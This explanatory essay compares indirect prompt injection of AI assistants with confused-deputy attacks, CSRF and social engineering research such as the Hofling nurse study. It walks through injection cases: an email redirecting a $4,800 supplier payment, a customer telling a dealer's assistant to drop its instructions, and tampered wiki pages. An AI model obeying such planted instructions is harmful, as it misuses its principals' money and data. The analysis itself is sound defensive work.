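# Confused deputies and social engineering as precedents for AI assistants that obey the wrong party

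## Whom an AI assistant works for, and how others give it orders

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Early assistants only answered questions, but current ones also act for people by searching files, sending mail, booking travel and paying bills, using access that a person or company has given them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that run all the time, each with its own computer, and work across whatever apps their user connects.

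An assistant with a job like that has to read text by strangers, and it sometimes carries out instructions they put there. This resembles two older problems. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that ends up using its own permissions for somebody who has no right to use them, like the compiler Norm Hardy described in 1988. Social engineering means getting a person to give access, information or money by deceiving or pressing them, as when a swindler poses as a director or a supplier and persuades an employee to send money. Security engineers and fraud departments have had decades to work out remedies. Whether those remedies work for AI assistants depends on how similar the failures are, and judging that requires knowing something about what happens when a message reaches an assistant.

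### One stream of text

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, describes how text reaches a model. The application that runs the assistant keeps a list of messages, each with a role tag that identifies the source of its text for the model. The five possible sources are OpenAI, the developer who built the application, the user, the model's own earlier output, and tools, which are other programs the model can call. A message near the start of the list names the available tools and gives instructions for using them.

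To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it, known as a tool call. Outside software then does the searching, sending or paying, and the application adds the result to the list as a new message with the tool tag. The model runs again on the longer list and may make another call, repeating the process until it writes a message marked as the end of its turn. The model never accesses the mailbox or the bank account itself, because it only produces text that other software acts on.

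The application, not the model, sets the role tags, so a tag records the channel through which text arrived, which often but not always indicates who wrote it. OpenAI defines the user role as input from end users or a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model. Developers may insert messages that the model never produced and tag them as the model's own. When an assistant opens an email, the result arrives with the tool tag, whoever sent the email.

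All of this then goes into the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The programmer Simon Willison regards this as the root of the problem. Language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The role tags are in the sequence too, but only as more material for the model to interpret. Whereas an ordinary program can keep its commands separate from its data, a language model receives both in the same sequence and has to work out which is which, and experiments are needed to measure how well it does so.

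### A message about $4,800

Suppose a firm sets up an AI assistant to read its incoming mail and pay its invoices. The firm writes standing instructions, connects the mailbox, and gives the assistant permission to make transfers from the company account. An accounts clerk gives it tasks, such as paying whatever falls due by Friday. One morning a message arrives that appears to come from a longtime supplier, to whom the firm really does owe $4,800. The sender writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks for the money to go to a new account.

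Suppliers do change banks, so the message may be genuine, but it may also come from someone with no connection to the supplier. A reader can't tell which from the wording, because a competent fraudster would write the same thing.

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an assistant, program or employee should act. The assistant here has two principals within the firm, the firm itself and the clerk. The firm is the operator, the business that sets up an assistant and gives it standing instructions. The clerk is the user, the person who gives the assistant its task in a conversation. In some applications the operator and user are the same person, and OpenAI notes that a model reached through its programming interface cannot determine whether a separate user exists. The assistant is a deputy, meaning a program, employee or assistant that uses permissions on behalf of someone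 else.

The supplier is a third party, meaning anyone whose text reaches the assistant but who has no right to instruct it. This is true of both the real supplier and an impostor. The real supplier is entitled to its money and can tell the firm where it banks, but it has no right to direct the firm's payments.

Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct injection, the person in the conversation types the text. In an example from OpenAI's Spec, a customer orders a car dealer's sales assistant to drop its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, and the assistant should decline. In indirect injection, the text is in something the assistant reads while working for someone else. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, 2026), following guidance from the security organisation OWASP, lists documents,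 email and tool output as routes. In its example, an assistant that summarises a customer's support ticket does not gain permission to send email because the ticket contains an order to send one.

The term "prompt injection" is used in different ways. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* covers only cases where a third party misleads the model, and describes prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". The customer at the car dealer's would fall outside that definition because he is a user, and so a principal of sorts, who claims more authority than the dealer gave him. The $4,800 message is different because its author has no authority at all.

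The firm's assistant is also badly exposed. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could control, and a way to communicate externally. He was concerned with data theft, but an assistant that can read and answer a company's mail has all three, and this one can also move money. OpenAI advises users against telling an agent to go through their email and do whatever seems necessary, because hidden instructions can more easily mislead a model whose task is loosely defined. Paying invoices from a mailbox is a somewhat narrower task, but it still requires the assistant to act on what outsiders write.

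### What the published rules say

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "constitution", a long document on how Claude should think and behave. In introducing it, Anthropic named Claude's principals as Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes principals fairly accurately as parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. Operators can shape and restrict what Claude does within limits that Anthropic sets, and users can give instructions within the operator's limits. Claude should give weight to third parties' interests without taking orders from them, so it should not cheat a supplier merely because the supplier is not its client. If a shared email contains an instruction, Claude should treat that as information and take it into account when acting on its principals' guidance.

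OpenAI's approach looks more like a table of ranks. The Model Spec is, in the terms of OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and its core is a "chain of command". The 2025 edition has these levels, with "developer" as OpenAI's word for the operator:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | In the firm's case |
|---|---|---|
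| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec | Prohibitions that neither the firm nor the clerk can lift |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through system messages | Rules for a particular product or type of user |
| Developer | The operator | The standing instructions on invoices |
| User | The user | The clerk's request to pay what falls due by Friday |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can displace | The tone of the assistant's replies |
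| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, images, the model's own earlier messages | The message about the new bank account |

Instructions from a higher level override those from a lower one, and at the same level a later instruction overrides an earlier one. The model should ignore instructions in the bottom row unless someone higher up delegates authority to them. For example, the clerk could tell the assistant to follow the steps on a certain web page, and those steps would then count as instructions.

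OpenAI saw that this exception could cause trouble. In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to apply the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an intruder has altered the page so that some of the steps would weaken the company's defences. Although the user delegated authority to the page, the assistant should stop, say what looks wrong, and ask whether the user wants those steps. In another example, a user pastes in an article without quotation marks and without having read to the end, where someone has added a request to forward private data to a stranger. The request is now wrongly tagged as part of the user's message, so it formally has the user's authority. Here too the assistant should do the innocent part of the task and ask about the rest. The general rule is that when an instruction's provenance (where it came from and what has influenced it) is unclear,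 the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything potentially harmful.

OpenAI replaced this edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address, so the company reorganised the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a division of authority familiar from the older text, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the editions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

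A few of the changes do bear on the $4,800. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of the three main sources of risk, whereas in 2025 it mentioned this only as one way for a model to end up with the wrong goal. But it has moved the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions from root level down to user level. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, so a busy clerk could presumably tell the assistant to stop being so careful. Mowshowitz regretted the demotion, though he reports an assessment by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference.

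The new edition contains an example very close to the firm's problem. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German article for IT professionals, mentions an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. So under OpenAI's current rules, it is fairly clear that the assistant should respond to the message by holding the payment and asking the clerk.

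The reason it should ask is less obvious than the ranking suggests. An invoice is an outsider's request for payment, and the firm set up the assistant so that suppliers' messages would lead to payments. An assistant that disregarded every request in the mailbox would never pay anybody. The standing instructions in effect delegate some authority to the mail, since the amount, the due date and the account number all come from third parties. The message is information rather than an order, but acting on the new account number in it is enough to lose the money. The principle that third parties have no authority rules out many actions, such as paying an extra $10,000 because an email orders it, but it does not by itself settle which facts the assistant should believe.

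These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may not always follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Cornelißen quotes the same admission from the new edition.

### Two kinds of principal confusion

Principal confusion occurs when an assistant treats a third party's instruction as if it came from a principal, or as if it had a principal's authority. These are different mistakes, but an observer who sees only the resulting action, such as a payment, could not tell which one the assistant made.

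One error is to mistake who wrote a message. The assistant treats the message about the new bank account as though the clerk or the firm had written it. The tag may be wrong, for instance because the clerk pasted the supplier's message into the conversation along with a request of her own. The error can also happen when the tag is right, if the model relies on something else, such as the text's wording or layout. If someone later asked the assistant who wanted the account changed, it would answer that the clerk did.

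The other is misplaced obedience. Here the assistant knows that the request came in an email from outside, though only in the sense that it could correctly say so if asked and use that fact in its work. It pays anyway, because the email contains an instruction and the model has learned to follow instructions. Clearer labels would help an assistant that mistakes the author, but they would do little for this one, which had already read the label correctly.

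The firm can also lose its money without any principal confusion. Suppose the assistant correctly treats the message as outside mail with no authority, but believes what it says. The firm has told the assistant to pay suppliers what they are owed, and the supplier seems to have a new account, so the assistant sends the $4,800 there. It still knows that it works for the firm, but it has mistaken a fraudster for the supplier, as an honest and loyal employee could.

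The transfer would look the same in the bank's records whichever of these happened. In each case, the assistant used a permission the firm had given it to make a kind of payment the firm wanted it to make, and no one had to break into anything.

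## The confused deputy in computer security

Tymshare sold time on its computers to outside customers. Around 1977, one customer wiped out the company's billing records without breaking into anything, just by running a compiler and typing in a file name. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the story and named the problem. Hardy called the story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

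### The compiler and the billing file

A compiler translates the code people write into a form a machine can run. Tymshare kept one in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file, and the compiler would write optional debugging output there.

Tymshare's staff also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to record statistics in STAT, another file in SYSX. The compiler needed its own permission to write to that file, and the staff gave it what Hardy calls a "home files license", which let a program write to files in the directory where it was stored.

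The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found its licence to write in SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

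Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm, but the result would have been the same either way. The fault is also hard to locate. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became wrong, without being changed, when the staff gave the compiler its licence for an unrelated purpose. To notice this in time, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then the solution wouldn't have been clear.

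### Repairs that fail

An obvious repair is to have the compiler check the file name before using it, but a file's name does not show who may write to it. The compiler could refuse any file in another directory, but customers had good reasons to send their output to other directories. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse only the name BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

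Another idea is to shrink the licence so that the compiler can write only to STAT. This would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT as the place for debugging output and wiped out the statistics. Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too. Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, goes further in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that the computer scientist Mark Miller started about a chatbot's explanation of the problem. Karp says that least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its job requires, solves other problems and has nothing to do with this one. That seems a little too strong. At Tymshare, least privilege would not have removed the fault, but the company would have lost some usage statistics instead of its billing records.

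The compiler could also check whether the customer has permission to write to the file. This is closer to a solution because the customer's permission is what matters. Karp objects that the deputy would then have to know the requester's permissions, which in many situations would violate policy or even the law. He gives the American law on medical privacy as an example.

Tymshare added a system call for "switching hats", a request to the operating system that let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using. The compiler would open STAT under its own licence and the debugging file under the customer's authority, so the system would refuse a customer who named BILL as the debugging file. This fixed the original case, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides access to files. The engineers found no obvious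 way to generalise the scheme, and the changes spread to different parts of the system.

The rules for opening a file had been growing more complicated for some time. New permissions created security problems in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke working programs. Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time he wrote the rules down.

### Authority from two sources

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer lent it his own authority by running it, and Tymshare had given it the licence. "The compiler serves two masters", he writes. It needed the licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not specify in its requests which authority to use. The operating system allowed a request if either authority was enough.

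"Confused" is a figure of speech here, because the compiler held no beliefs about who owned BILL and nobody deceived it.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace the problem to two features of the system's design. The first is ambient authority, meaning permission that applies automatically to whatever a program does. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when the right sort of person walks up to it. On the Unix operating system, for example, a program opens a file by giving the file's name, and it has no way to specify in the request which permission to use.

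With keys, the compiler could hold one from Tymshare for its own records and take another from the customer for the debugging output. As long as it used each key for its proper purpose, the accident couldn't happen. Miller and his colleagues note that keys make this separation possible but don't guarantee it. A program that tries every key it has until one fits will make the same mistake as before.

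The second feature is that naming a resource is separate from having permission to use it. At Tymshare, the customer supplied the name BILL, the company gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX, and the operating system combined the two only when it handled the request. Anyone who knew the file's name could put it in a request, even without permission to open the file. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits a particular use of it. A customer without permission to write to BILL would have no such capability to pass to the compiler.

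Karp offers a definition that fits all this in one line: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." It is a good working definition, though it may be too narrow. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, give what they believe is the first formal one. Take any file that an attacker would like to change, and look at what it contains after the attacker and the deputy have both run. The system is free of confused deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions is true for every such file:

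- The file would have had the same contents whatever the attacker had done.
- The attacker could have written those contents to the file directly, using only the attacker's own permissions.

If the first condition holds, the attacker had no influence over the file, and if the second holds, the attacker did not need a deputy. BILL meets neither condition, because its contents depended on the customer's choices and the customer could not have written to it directly.

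This definition also covers cases in which the outsider doesn't choose the resource. Suppose a web server copies whatever a visitor types into a protected database. The server's programmers chose the database, but the visitor controls what goes into it, which is enough to break both conditions. Rajani and his co-authors call this implicit designation, as opposed to the explicit designation at Tymshare.

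The message about the $4,800 is closer to the web server example. The assistant pays from the firm's account that it is supposed to use for suppliers, and the fraudster only provides a number that goes into the payment order.

This definition is broad enough to forbid a lot of useful behaviour, so Rajani and colleagues allow exceptions. A compiler that charges customers by the size of their programs, for example, has to let them influence the billing file. The designer can mark code that is meant to act on an outsider's input as "endorsed", and the definition then excludes that code. An assistant that pays invoices would need such an endorsement for amounts and due dates. Whether the firm should also endorse changes of bank details is a business decision that can't be settled by the formal definition.

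### Whether access lists can solve the problem

Most computer systems control access with access control lists (ACLs). An ACL belongs to a file or other resource and records who may do what with it. When a request arrives, the system looks up the requester's identity and the operation in the resource's ACL, then allows or denies the request.

Hardy left it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve his problem. Tyler Close took up the question at HP Laboratories in *ACLs don't* (2009), which argues that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two parties, because the system does not keep the necessary information as messages pass from one party to the next.

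Tymshare's statistics file shows how this works. The customer sends a message to the compiler, which sends a message to the operating system that guards the file.

| What is happening | What the operating system receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler records its statistics | Compiler, write, STAT | Allow |
| The compiler writes debugging output to a file the customer named, which happens to be STAT | Compiler, write, STAT | Refuse |

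The middle column is the same in both rows, so any rule based only on this information must give the same answer for both, and one of those answers will be wrong. A longer or more carefully written list doesn't help. The rule needs to take into account that the name came from the customer, and that fact last appeared in the customer's message to the compiler.

The argument depends on the parties being mutually suspicious, meaning they do not trust one another with their resources. If Tymshare had been willing to let any customer overwrite STAT, "allow" would have been correct in both rows.

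The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, rejected Close's paper, and Close posted the rejection alongside it. The logic above is still sound, and Rajani and colleagues reached a matching result seven years later. In their formal model, ordinary access checks do not stop the attack on the compiler.

Real systems may not have to be so limited, because the operating system could receive more information. In *Calculus for Access Control*, a theoretical treatment of who may do what in a network of computers, the party making a request can be a combination of users or machines. An access list could then have one entry for the compiler alone and another for the compiler together with the customer. The two rows of the table would differ, and Close's argument would not apply. But the compiler would have to mark each request correctly as its own or as a joint one, which is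 Tymshare's hat-switching again. So Close is right about access lists in their usual form, but a system can avoid the problem if the operating system is also told which requests are joint.

Programming systems such as Java have tried a different addition, called stack inspection. Before a sensitive operation, the system checks that all the code in the current chain of calls has permission. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007), in *Beyond stack inspection*, describe a known flaw: the check misses code that has finished running, even though that code may have influenced what happens next, for instance by leaving behind a file name. At Tymshare, a strict check would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because the customer who started it had no right to write to STAT.

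A cruder fix is for the deputy to act as the requester. *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019) proposes a simple test in which Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's. If Bob cannot call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, the system is vulnerable. Karp expected designers to reply that Bob could log in to Carol's service as Alice. That passes the test, but it gives Bob all of Alice's permissions there when he needs permission for only one task.

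Some security engineers think advocates of capabilities overstate their case. A contributor to *Do capabilities work?*, a 2015 discussion on a cryptography mailing list, complained about cherry-picked examples in which capabilities do well and access lists do badly, and said one could also construct examples that favor access lists. This is a reasonable objection to replacing access lists everywhere, but access lists still fail in the three-party case.

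### Forged requests in web browsers

Web browsers had the same fault on a much larger scale. When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies the session. The browser attaches the cookie to every request it sends to the bank, so the customer doesn't have to enter a password for each page.

Browsers traditionally sent a bank's cookie with requests to the bank, whichever page had caused them. If a customer also visited a malicious site, code on that site could make the browser send the bank a request, perhaps to transfer money, and the cookie would go with it. This is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF). The malicious site never needs to see the cookie or learn the customer's password.

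The bank accepts the request because it came from an authorised user's browser. Schneier's *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* quotes researchers who explain that websites typically verify only this, and not that the user asked for the request. The mistake is easy to make because users usually did ask for the requests their browsers send.

Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on Close's website, compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. The browser holds the user's credentials and works for the user, but it also carries out instructions in the pages it displays. A request to the bank does not show whether it came from the user or from a page. The address of the bank's page corresponds to the name BILL at Tymshare, and the cookie corresponds to the compiler's licence.

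The essay's main subject is a related attack called clickjacking, in which an attacker places an invisible copy of a real page over something harmless, such as a game. The user tries to click on the game but instead clicks a button on the hidden page. Because the user really did press the button, a site that confirmed this would still misinterpret the click as intentional.

The most popular fix for forged requests, according to Waterken, is a secret token. The bank puts an unguessable number into its own transfer form and refuses any transfer request without it. Browsers do not let a page from one site read the contents of another site's pages, so the malicious page cannot get the number. The cookie is no longer enough, because the sender must also deliberately include the token.

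In a 2009 discussion of web standards, Close supported a new kind of browser request that would carry no automatic credentials, and compared it to moving to a programming language in which a class of memory errors cannot occur. Jonas Sicking, another participant, doubted that it would eliminate the attacks, because programmers might well write a library that added the permission token to every request, making the permission automatic again. Close conceded that poor application design could undo the protection. The draft standard warned against permissions such as one to delete whatever item a request names, because an attacker may be able to change the name, a risk that permission to delete one specified item avoids.

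Stachowiak, an engineer at Apple, raised a more practical difficulty in the same period. Websites everywhere already relied on cookies to keep people logged in, and nobody had a clear plan for removing them. Two further repairs leave cookies in place. In an origin check, the browser reports which site's page caused a request, and the bank refuses requests that other sites caused. The SameSite setting lets a website tell the browser not to attach a cookie to requests that come from other sites. In 2020 Google's Chrome began applying a moderate version of this setting by default, which protected many websites whose owners had done nothing.

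Origin checks let the bank see where a request came from, which it previously couldn't. SameSite cookies limit when the browser sends the bank's cookies with requests from other sites, without changing the bank's own rules. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2013) had proposed a similar measure, in which a site would list the pages whose requests could carry its credentials.

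Czeskis and colleagues still described forged requests as one of the top threats on the web, and said that existing defences were either incomplete or hard to deploy. Four years later OWASP dropped forged requests from its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. It had found them in only about 5% of applications, and credited the defences built into programming frameworks. The decline is less clear in the rankings of MITRE, a research organisation that ranks software weaknesses using published vulnerability reports and placed this one fourth in 2024. The two figures measure different things, since many reports can come from small, poorly maintained programs while most big sites are safe. Together they suggest that a good defence protects only the software that uses it.

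These repairs were possible because a browser handles each page separately and tracks which page caused each request. A language model receives all its input in one sequence, which is a reason to doubt that similar repairs would work for it.

### Another customer's account

The confused deputy problem also occurs in cloud computing. Many companies keep their data with a cloud provider and hire an outside service to monitor it. Each company creates a role (a named set of permissions) in its cloud account, allows the service to use the role, and tells the service the role's name. The service can then enter the accounts of many customers. If a dishonest customer gives it the name of another customer's role, the service may use the access that the other customer granted to enter that customer's account, and report what it finds to the dishonest one.

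Amazon's cloud business deals with this through an "external ID". The service assigns each customer a different identifier and includes it in every request it makes for that customer. The customer's account refuses requests with any other identifier. The identifier doesn't have to be secret, because its purpose is to show which customer the service is acting for, the information missing from the table above.

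In Miller's thread, Karp attributes this problem to a system in which one party can act for another only by impersonating it. This differs from the common view that customers are to blame for making their access settings too permissive.

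## Employees deceived by impersonated authority

Employees who misuse their permissions for an outsider often do so because they believe something false about who is asking. A clerk might send a swindler the firm's money because she thinks he is the finance director, and she might be right to send it if he were. The compiler at Tymshare could not be deceived in this way because it had no beliefs about its customers.

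### How the deception works

Suppose the firm has no AI assistant and the clerk pays the invoices herself. One Friday afternoon a man calls and says he is the finance director. He knows which supplier the firm is about to pay, and he wants the $4,800 to go to a new account before the bank closes.

The caller gives the director's name, speaks confidently and knows something about the firm's business. The clerk infers from these signs that she is speaking to the director. She could check, but she has little time, and a junior employee may find it awkward to question a director's identity. So she makes the transfer with her own login, and the bank accepts it because she is entitled to make transfers.

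Most of this is reasonable behaviour. Colleagues recognise one another by signs like these, and a clerk who demanded proof from every caller would get very little done. But a sign is good evidence of a role only if people without that role would find it hard to produce, and a stranger can easily learn a director's name. Uniforms have the same weakness. *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, an article on the teaching website Simply Psychology, mentions a 1974 study by Bickman in which people obeyed a uniformed guard more than a civilian, whether or not anyone was watching them. Bickman thought they most likely did so because they saw the guard's orders as legitimate.

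The clerk's transfer meets the formal definition of a confused deputy attack given by Rajani and his co-authors, since the caller decided where the money went and could not have sent it there himself. The cause is different, though, because the clerk, unlike Hardy's compiler, could have said that she was acting on the director's authority. Her mistake was about who was on the telephone. Keeping different people's authority separate would have saved Tymshare's billing records, but it would not have been enough to save the $4,800.

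If the swindler posed as the supplier instead, the firm could still lose its money, but there would be no principal confusion, as with the AI assistant. The fake supplier, unlike the fake director, does not claim the right to instruct the clerk.

When the request arrives by email, investigators call the fraud business email compromise. The criminal may imitate the address of a director or supplier, or break into the real mailbox and write from there. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) counted 24,768 such complaints for 2025, with reported losses of about $3 billion, or roughly $120,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud had higher reported losses, at $8.6 billion.

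The centre received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds that year, according to Matishak's *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses*. So business email compromise made up about 2.5% of those complaints but about a seventh of the money lost. These figures cover only what victims reported to the FBI, so the true losses are probably higher.

### The nurses and Dr Smith

Researchers can't tell from the losses why employees comply, so they have to make the request themselves and watch what people do. In the best-known attempt, published in 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses in a hospital would follow a dangerous order from a doctor they had never met.

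A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. He told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the daily maximum on its label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. The pills were a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient received one.

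Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses had not checked the label or noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but trusted the doctor's expertise over the label and assumed that the dose must be safe. The interviews therefore don't support the conclusion that nearly all nurses will knowingly give an overdose if a doctor orders it. A warning on the label in larger print might have helped the first group but probably not the second.

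The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. The hospital's rule against such orders therefore gave little protection. A nurse who applied it to Dr Smith would have had to treat him differently from the doctors she knew.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse. The comparison is loose, since most of these people were students and none of them was on the phone with an impatient doctor. Still, it gives companies good reason not to rely on employees' predictions about whether an impostor could fool them.

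In 1977 Rank and Jacobson published a second version of the experiment with a very different result.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the caller gave | A doctor none of the nurses had met | A real doctor whose name the nurses knew |
| Drug | Invented for the study | Valium, which the nurses knew |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses free to consult them |
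| Nurses ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Whether nurses obey a dangerous telephone order depends heavily on the circumstances, so Hofling's 95% is not a general rate of obedience to authority.

The comparison can't show which circumstance mattered, because Rank and Jacobson changed three at once. The two studies also took place about a decade apart, and nurses' attitudes to doctors may have changed in between. Other research offers some evidence that colleagues make a difference. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Of the 740 volunteers, 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. Eight factors affected whether they did so, including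 group pressure to disobey and the experimenter's legitimacy.

However, having colleagues nearby does not always stop people from following a wrong order. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, in which 48 hospital teams treated a simulated child in an emergency. Someone working with the researchers played a senior doctor and gave each team an incorrect drug order, which 24 teams followed. Teams followed the order more often when their members challenged one another poorly and when the senior doctor acted more hierarchically.

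The two nurse studies also do not show whether nurses can recognise an impostor. The caller in the second study used the name of a real doctor, which should have made him more convincing than the unknown Dr Smith. Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects, and can interact normally with colleagues, will not give an overdose just because a doctor orders it. If that is right, the nurses' knowledge of Valium protected the patients, because it let them see that the order was dangerous whoever had given it.

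A clerk who receives new bank details cannot tell from the account number whether the request is fraudulent. She can protect the firm only by finding out who is asking, for instance by calling the supplier on a number the firm already has. She is closer to Hofling's nurses, who had no experience of the drug, than to Rank and Jacobson's, who knew it, though unlike her, Hofling's nurses could check a label.

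Responsibility may matter too, since Dr Smith promised to sign the form himself and a nurse could have felt that the decision was his. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses, asking each to recall the last time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order. The circumstances of the two kinds of incident did not differ significantly, but nurses who had obeyed and nurses who had refused differed in whom they held responsible for possible harm to the patient. This fits Milgram's theory that obedient people see themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes, although nurses who had obeyed also had a motive to remember it that way.

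### What a claimed role adds

The nurse experiments did not test whether nurses would obey the same order from an ordinary person who did not claim to be a doctor, so they cannot show how much of the compliance came from the doctor's authority. An experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands made a similar comparison.

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullee, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people to visit 118 employees in their offices and ask for their office keys. The visitors followed a script, and half of them used authority to persuade the employee. The researchers had already given a randomly chosen half of the employees information about social engineering. Of the employees who had not received it, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had.

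The claim to authority made no significant difference. With roughly 60 people in each half, the experiment would probably have missed even a difference of 15 percentage points, so authority may well have had some effect. But a majority of the uninformed employees gave up their keys, and it seems many would have done so for a visitor who claimed no authority. The result was similar in *Physical location of smart key activators*, a related study from Twente, where 58.6% of employees gave their key to a stranger.

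Social engineers seem to think that authority is important. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (Bullée, 2018) examined 74 attacks described in four books by social engineers and found that the attackers used authority considerably more often than any other principle of persuasion. But these were successful attacks, chosen by people with an interest in telling good stories, and how often a technique appears in them doesn't show whether the attacks would have failed without it.

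The two findings may be compatible if people comply with requests that seem normal for the person making them, since rank is only one way to make a request seem normal. A telephone experiment at Arizona State University offers some support. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues called the work telephones of 3,000 staff and faculty who did not know about the study. A recorded message asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number, which American employers and tax officials use to identify people. To protect the participants, the system recorded whether they pressed any digits but not which ones.

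The researchers randomly divided the telephones into ten groups of 300 and varied the call from group to group. In all, 148 people entered something. The researchers excluded 37 who later said the call had not convinced them and counted the other 111 as "possibly tricked", or 3.7% of the telephones they called. Most of the calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must have been higher.

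| What the researchers varied | Possibly tricked | Possibly tricked | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the caller claimed to be | Tax agency: 3 of 600 | University pay office: 39 of 600 | Yes |
| Area code of the number | Washington: 2 of 300 | Toll-free: 12 of 300 | Yes, narrowly |
| Name on the telephone's display | None: 21 of 300 | Pay office: 31 of 300 | No |
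| Reason given | Reward: 19 of 600 | Threat: 23 of 600 | No |

Claiming to be the recipient's own employer made by far the largest difference. The university's human resources department had objected to the use of its name, so the researchers invented a pay office with a plausible one.

The comparison in the top row is a little unfair, because the calls from the supposed pay office also came from a local area code, while those from the supposed tax agency came from a Washington one. In another group, which received the tax agency's call from a local number, 6 of 300 people were possibly tricked, compared with 21 of 300 for the pay office's threatening call, also from a local number. The gap therefore shrinks from thirteenfold to 3.5-fold, which is still substantial.

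There are at least two possible explanations for why the employer call was more convincing than the tax call. An employer has an ordinary reason to ask about payroll details. The public had also heard many warnings about fake tax officials, and most of those who explained why they had not believed the tax call said either that the agency doesn't make such calls or that they already knew about the scam. The experiment can't separate the effect of the employer's standing from the effect of people's familiarity with tax scams.

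An employee might check a caller's story against caller ID, the number and sometimes the name that a telephone displays, but criminals can falsify, or "spoof", it. In their summary, Tu and colleagues single out spoofed caller ID as a significant factor, but their results only partly support this. A toll-free number did better than a Washington one. The displayed name, which is closer to what most people would call a spoofed identity, raised the rate from 7.0% to 10.3%, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the name had no effect.

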